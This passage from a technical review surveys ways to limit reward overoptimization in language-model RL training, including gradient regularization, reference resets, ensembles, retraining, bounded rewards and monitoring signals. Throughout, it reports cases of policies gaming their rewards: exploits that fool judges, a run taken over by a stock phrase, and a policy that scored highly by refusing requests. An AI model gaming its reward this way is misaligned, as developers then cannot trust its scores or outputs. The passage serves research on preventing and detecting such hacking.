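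Reasoning models pose a different difficulty for a chi-squared penalty on whole responses because their responses are long. If a policy makes each of 1,000 tokens 5% more likely than the reference did, the KL divergence is about 49, but the probability ratio for the whole response is more than 10²¹. The chi-squared penalty would then be enormous for a modest change in style, and a few samples would dominate any estimate of it. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test long chains of thought, where this would matter most.

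## What can take the penalty's place?

Besides adding a KL or chi-squared penalty, a developer can change how the optimizer searches for reward, correct the reward, or stop the run before quality falls. Some of these methods work with β set to zero. Others build on a KL penalty or were tested with a weak one in place.

### A penalty on steep slopes

Ackermann and colleagues propose gradient regularization, which puts no limit on how far the policy moves. It instead discourages training from climbing peaks where the reward changes sharply with small changes in the weights. Let J(φ) be the average proxy reward of a policy with weights φ. The gradient ∇J gives the rate at which the reward rises as each weight increases, and its length ‖∇J‖ measures the overall steepness. The trainer maximizes

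$$J(\phi) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\|\nabla J(\phi)\|^2$$

where γ sets the strength of the regularization.

The exact gradient of the added term involves second derivatives, which are expensive for a large model, so the team approximates it with a finite difference. The trainer computes the ordinary gradient g, moves the weights by a tiny step εg in the direction that lowers the reward, and computes the gradient g′ there. It then restores the original weights and updates them with

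$$g + \frac{\gamma}{\varepsilon}\,(g' - g)$$

Where the slope is constant, g′ equals g and the correction is zero. At the foot of a narrow peak, the slope gets steeper as the policy climbs, so g′ is smaller than g and the correction shrinks the update. With γ = 0.03 and ε = 0.001, one of the team's settings, a gradient 4% smaller at the lower point is enough to reverse the update. In the GSM8K runs, γ and ε were both 0.001, so the update was g′, the gradient from the slightly worse point.

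Both gradients use the same sampled responses, so the method adds little computation. In the team's math runs, sampling took 7.4 seconds per step, and regularization lengthened the weight update from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds, adding about 1% to the whole step. The trainer also needs no reference model.

### From flat peaks to accurate rewards

The justification links steepness to errors in the reward model. If small changes to the weights barely affect the reward, small changes to the responses should barely affect it either. Two nearly identical responses should have nearly the same true quality, so a reward model that scores them far apart has misjudged the difference. A policy that often writes such pairs is therefore in a region where the reward model is inaccurate.

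Ackermann and colleagues turn this into a bound. Suppose the true rewards of two similar responses can differ by at most d. Let P be the chance that two sampled responses are this similar but have proxy scores more than K apart, with K larger than d. The reward model's Bradley–Terry loss on the policy's responses then exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

$$2\,\big(\sigma(K) - \sigma(d)\big)^2 P$$

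If d is 0.5, K is 3 and a tenth of the pairs qualify, the excess is at least 0.022. That is small compared with 0.693, the loss from guessing, but the actual excess may be larger.

The proof treats a response as a point in continuous space and the policy as a Gaussian distribution with a fixed spread. It also assumes that both the proxy and the true reward change smoothly from one response to the next. Text doesn't fit these assumptions well. One wrong digit can make a correct solution wrong, so the true reward can change sharply between nearly identical responses.

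The bound also implies errors only where the reward is steep, and the reward can be wrong where it is flat too. If a judge accepts a stock phrase in any wording and after any question, small changes to the response don't affect the reward, so gradient regularization has nothing to penalize. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the method could even encourage hacking in such a case, though they did not see this happen. The stock phrase that took over Zhao and colleagues' run might be a flat exploit like this, but nobody has measured it.

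The available measurements support the link. In a summarization run, the gradient norm, the sharpness of the reward around the policy and the Bradley–Terry loss fell together. With strong regularization, the loss for a 0.5-billion-parameter policy fell below its value at the start of training. The reward model had become more accurate on the policy's new responses than on the kind of responses it was trained on. This did not happen with a KL penalty or with the reference resets described below.

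### Results with β at zero

The team tested gradient regularization without a KL penalty, using the same tasks as the previous section. The figures are accuracy for GSM8K and win rates for AlpacaFarm.

| Task and reward | Policy size | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, LLM judge | 0.5B | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| GSM8K, LLM judge | 1.5B | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 0.5B | 16.9% | 18.5% |
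| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 1.5B | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 3B | 52.8% | 59.2% |

Some of this gain probably has little to do with exploitation. Regularization also raised accuracy when a rule graded the answers, from 52.1% to 56.2% for the smaller policy and from 72.9% to 75.7% for the larger one. The GSM8K runs with regularization used a higher learning rate than those with a KL penalty, and the team doesn't report trying the higher rate with the penalty. But neither point accounts for the result for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, whose accuracy fell to 1.9% when it was trained against the same judge without regularization.

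For AlpacaFarm, the team repeated the entire 1.5-billion-parameter pipeline three times, including the reward model. Gradient regularization beat the KL penalty each time, by a small margin of 1.6 to 3.2 points. However, the largest policy had 3 billion parameters and no response exceeded 1,024 tokens, so it is unclear whether the method works for long chains of thought.

### Moving the anchor

A reference reset keeps the KL penalty but periodically replaces the reference policy with the current one. With a fixed reference, the divergence keeps growing until the penalty dominates the objective, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). *DeepSeekMath* reset the reference between rounds of training, and NVIDIA's ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) did so to keep long runs from stalling.

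NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model in eight consecutive runs with a KL coefficient of β = 0.0001. When the team simply extended the first run, the validation score on Codeforces dropped sharply. They reset the reference model and the optimizer's internal state, then continued with the same settings, and validation scores rose again. They argue that dropping the penalty makes most sense for base models, which have to change a lot, whereas their model could already write coherent chains of thought. All of their rewards came from programs, so the results don't show whether resets help against a flawed learned reward.

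Ackermann and colleagues tested resetting the reference model every 200 steps on TL;DR, a task of summarizing Reddit posts, using a gold reward model to measure quality. For the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the win rate against reference summaries rose from 62.2% with a fixed reference model to 78.1% with resets. For the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, it rose from 68.5% to 76.4%. Qwen2.5 gained 16 points at 0.5 billion parameters but did not improve at 1.5 billion, where it scored 82.5% with a fixed reference model and 82.0% with resets.

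On AlpacaFarm, resets did no better than an ordinary KL penalty, with win rates of 17.4%, 27.1% and 49.2% for the three sizes. Those runs had at most 1,000 steps and stopped early, so they had little room for several long rounds. On TL;DR, longer intervals between resets gave better results, but the team found that 400-step intervals took too much compute.

### Why resets allow more drift

Moving the reference policy between rounds weakens the penalty over a whole run, as it does with the Kimi loss. If each round reaches its optimum, k rounds at coefficient β lead to the same policy as one round at β/k. Suppose the initial reference policy uses a trick in one response out of 100,000, and the trick earns one more point than any other response. At β = 0.3, each round multiplies the odds of the trick by e^(1/0.3), or about 28.

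| Rounds | Share of responses with the trick |
|---|---|
| 1, the same as a fixed reference | 0.03% |
| 2 | 0.8% |
| 3 | 18% |
| 4 | 86% |
| 5 | 99.4% |

With a fixed reference, the share would stay at 0.03% however long the run continued.

The gains on TL;DR can't come from a tighter limit on drift. In one comparison, Ackermann and colleagues used β = 0.3 with resets and β = 0.06 without. The two optima should coincide after five rounds, and the proxy rewards were similar by about that point, but the gold reward was clearly higher with resets. They attribute this to continuing each round well after the reward has stopped rising. The gradient norm and the reward model's loss fall during that time, so the next round starts in a region where the reward model is more accurate.

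*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* gives a different reason for using resets. With a penalty toward a fixed reference, or with no penalty, training can make the best response exponentially rare even while the average reward rises, and recovering it can then take exponentially many steps. Resets allow a strong penalty in every round, which under the theory's conditions keeps the best response at least half as likely as under the base model for most prompts. However, the theory takes the reward as given, so "best" means highest-scoring, and the guarantee applies even when the highest-scoring response is an exploit.

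The timing of a reset matters because resetting after a flaw has spread makes the flawed policy the new reference, and the penalty then resists removing the flaw. GRPO's usual estimator makes this worse because its pull toward behavior the policy has abandoned has no upper limit. Liu, Liu and colleagues note that ProRL used the k₂ loss instead, which pulls less strongly. With either estimator, a developer who uses a learned reward should check quality before each reset.

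### Several reward models instead of one

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models trained with different random seeds or data. These models tend to agree on familiar responses and disagree on strange ones, so their disagreement can serve as a warning, unavailable from a single model, that a score is close to a guess.

The simplest rule averages the ensemble's scores. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes two more pessimistic rules that Coste and colleagues developed in 2023. Worst-case optimization uses the lowest score, and uncertainty-weighted optimization subtracts a multiple λ of the variance from the average. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) applied all three rules with five reward models and tried values of λ from 0.01 to 0.5.

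Suppose five reward models give an exploit scores of 4, 4, 4, 1 and 0, and all five give a good response a 2. The exploit wins on average score, 2.6 to 2. It loses 0 to 2 under the worst-case rule, and about 1.1 to 2 under the uncertainty-weighted rule with λ = 0.5. But if all five models give the exploit a 4, it wins under all three rules.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that when a policy is trained on the average of n unbiased reward models, the gap between its true reward and the best achievable value shrinks as 1/√n, so quadrupling the ensemble would roughly halve the gap. The result doesn't cover reward models that share a flaw, because they are biased, and adding more of them doesn't remove the flaw. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), ensembles hold up better when their members differ in pretraining and not only in fine-tuning,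 though even then all members share some failures.

Pretraining reward models separately takes a lot of compute, and so does running five of them on every response. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists several designs that need less. One shares a single network among several scoring heads, another trains small adapters on a common network, and a third averages the weights of several reward models into one. Sharing parts saves compute but probably also makes shared errors more likely.

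Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, tested averaging the weights of five reward models fine-tuned from the same base model. They trained Gemma2-2B using PPO on about 33,000 prompts and had DeepSeek-V3 compare its answers with those of the starting policy. After one pass through the data, the policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 0.1% with a single unmodified reward model and 60.7% with the averaged one. The win rate with the averaged model fell during a second pass, so averaging delayed overoptimization but did not prevent it. All of these runs had a weak KL penalty (β = 0.005).

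### Retraining on the policy's own responses

Ensembles help a developer recognize unfamiliar responses. A developer can also make those responses familiar to the reward model by collecting new preferences on the policy's current responses and retraining the reward model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of this process, in most cases with eight random seeds. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labeled them. They trained a much smaller reward model on the labels, then trained a 410-million-parameter policy against it for 6,000 PPO steps.

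Overoptimization shrank from round to round, but some remained after the fourth in every design tested. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. By far the best way to use the data was to train each new reward model on all the rounds so far. Over four rounds, this means training on ten rounds' worth of data instead of four.

The starting point of each round mattered too. Restarting from the original checkpoint was robust, but it discards what the policy has learned. Policies that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover if they had overoptimized early. Reference resets carry the same risk, since they also continue from the current policy.

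The KL coefficient was 0.0001, so a response that becomes 100,000 times as likely loses only about 0.001 points of reward. This makes the experiment close to a test without a penalty. But the test favors retraining, because the same gold reward model labeled the data and measured the result. Retraining can bring a reward model's scores closer to the labeler's, but it can't correct an exploit that the labeler also scores highly.

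These results look better than those of Baldo and colleagues, who retrained only once and on pairs that targeted known habits. Wolf and colleagues labeled whatever the policy wrote, over several rounds, which also covers errors that nobody has noticed. Their method needs a steady supply of new labels, and if people provide them, labeling will usually be its largest cost.

### Making high scores worth less

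Another option is to leave the reward model alone and change how much its scores count. Fu and colleagues found that a reward model's preferences matched an outside judge's fairly well until the reward model was about 80% confident that the policy's answer beat the starting policy's. Beyond that point, greater confidence was a poor guide to quality. On the Bradley–Terry scale, 80% confidence corresponds to a lead of 1.4 points.

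Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), uses this probability as the reward:

$$R_{\text{PAR}}(q,o) = \sigma\big(R(q,o) - R(q,o_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

where o_ref is a response from the starting policy to the same prompt. If the lead grows from 0 to 1 point, the reward rises from 0.50 to 0.73. If it grows from 5 to 6, the reward rises by only 0.004. The policy still gains from being better than it was at the start, but it has little reason to chase extreme scores. One reference response per prompt was enough in the team's tests, and a developer could generate it before training.

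In the Gemma2-2B experiment, PAR reached a win rate of 70.8%, compared with 0.1% for the unmodified reward. Rescaling scores to the range between the lowest and highest seen so far reached 67.0%, but unlike PAR, it got worse during a second pass through the data. Clipping scores to within one standard deviation of their running average also limits the reward, but it had a win rate of 0.0%.

These runs also had a KL penalty, with β = 0.005. In the same setup, raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward and raised the win rate, and putting a hard cap on the reward had a similar effect. So a stronger penalty and a bounded reward seem to be partial substitutes, at least under PPO.

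The benefit was smaller under GRPO. With Llama-3.1-8B, the win rate for the unmodified reward fell from about 68% to 52% between steps 1,700 and 4,200. With PAR it also fell, but ended near 62%. With Qwen3-4B, neither version collapsed, and the unmodified reward finished slightly ahead, at 84% against 81%. Fu and colleagues suggest that PAR helps PPO mainly by stabilizing the network that predicts rewards, which GRPO doesn't have.

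GRPO's division by the standard deviation probably weakens PAR as well. If five responses score 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5 and 4 points above the reference, the top response has an advantage of 1.26 without shaping. PAR compresses the five rewards into the range from 0.88 to 0.98, but dividing by their small standard deviation spreads them out again, so the top response still has an advantage of 0.98. Dr. GRPO, which skips the division, would preserve the compression, but Fu and colleagues did not test it.

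PAR also never changes which response to a prompt scores highest, so a response that ranks first because the reward model overrates it stays first. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR has little effect on the quality of the best checkpoint. It mainly helps by keeping quality near its peak for longer, which gives the developer more time to stop training.

### When to stop

All of these methods seem to delay or reduce overoptimization more reliably than they prevent it, so a developer still has to decide when to end the run. The simplest rule is a fixed number of steps, as when DeepSeek limited preference rewards to the last 400 steps of R1's training. But a safe number for one run may be too high for the next. *SimHack* (2026) draws on 325 reinforcement learning runs on programming tasks. When hacking took hold depended on the recipe and on chance, as well as on how readily the starting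 policy hacked. Sampling more responses per prompt made hacking start sooner. The paper's simulator predicted the onset better than five real runs of the same recipe did, so a developer can't rely on the timing seen in even several trial runs.

The alternative is to monitor the run. The table compares four signals.

| Signal | Can catch | Can miss | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluator | Falling quality | Exploits that fool both graders | Scoring by a second, often stronger model |
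| KL divergence from the start | Collapse and runaway drift | Exploits in a small share of responses | Running the reference model on some responses |
| Gradient norm | The start of a steep exploit | Flat exploits, and exploits that have already taken over | Almost none |
| Response length | Padding, repetition, empty answers | Exploits that leave length unchanged | None |

Only an independent evaluator measures quality directly. Its cost depends on how often it runs. If a run samples 512 responses per step and the evaluator scores 500 responses every 50 steps, the evaluator scores about one response for every 51 that the training judge scores. At 20 times the price per token, as for the gold judge in *Rubric Dropout*, it would add about 39% to the cost of judging. With 500 responses, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2 points, so a single lower score isn't a good reason to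 stop. Waiting until several scores in a row fall below the peak, then returning to the saved checkpoint from before the decline, is safer.

A recipe without a KL penalty can still measure KL divergence, and the reference model only has to run occasionally. A sudden rise is worth investigating, as when Zhao and colleagues' policy collapsed into a stock phrase. But no particular value shows that quality has started to fall, and small exploits are easy to overlook. If a trick goes from appearing in one response in 100,000 to one in 20, the divergence rises by only about 0.4, whereas a modest change in style added 49 in the earlier example of a 1,000-token response.

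Monitoring the gradient norm at every update takes no extra computation. When Ackermann and colleagues trained against a judge without regularization, the norm rose as hacking began. However, it also jumps after each reference reset, when nothing is wrong. And once every response in a group earns the same reward from the same exploit, the group no longer contributes to the gradient. The norm can therefore look normal both before an exploit appears and after it has taken over. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) instead uses the gradients of individual responses to identify hacks. In its experiments, the share of hacked responses grew gradually before they dominated, which left time to detect them.

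Response length is the easiest signal to misread. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes training a model to predict which of two research ideas would do better. Near step 24,000, its responses became very long and the reward fell sharply. The responses then shrank to nine tokens, and the reward recovered. The paper calls this reward hacking because the model had stopped reasoning, but the reward still depended on the correct answer, so the predictions may have been as good as before. In Rufus-Air, shorter responses were a sign that the team had fixed an exploit. A sudden change in length is a reason to read the responses, but it is weak evidence of their quality on its own.

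A bounded training reward can also help decide when to stop. With PAR, the reward levels off while the win rate is still high, and Fu and colleagues suggest stopping around then. Ackermann and colleagues recommend training past the plateau within each round between resets, because their reward model became more accurate after the reward had leveled off. But their KL coefficients were at least 0.2, compared with 0.005 for PAR, so their policies were much more strongly restrained. Without such a restraint, continuing past the plateau looks risky.

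Since the easily computed signals are ambiguous, they are best used to decide when to look more closely. *Scaling Up RL* tracked KL divergence, entropy, response length and held-out scores together. When length suddenly jumped in the third run, the researchers found that the model was repeating its answers and failing to stop, and they added a penalty for that. Their held-out scores were trustworthy because programs computed most of them. With a learned reward, someone also has to read a sample of responses, which is how Liu, Yu and colleagues discovered that their high-scoring policy was refusing requests.
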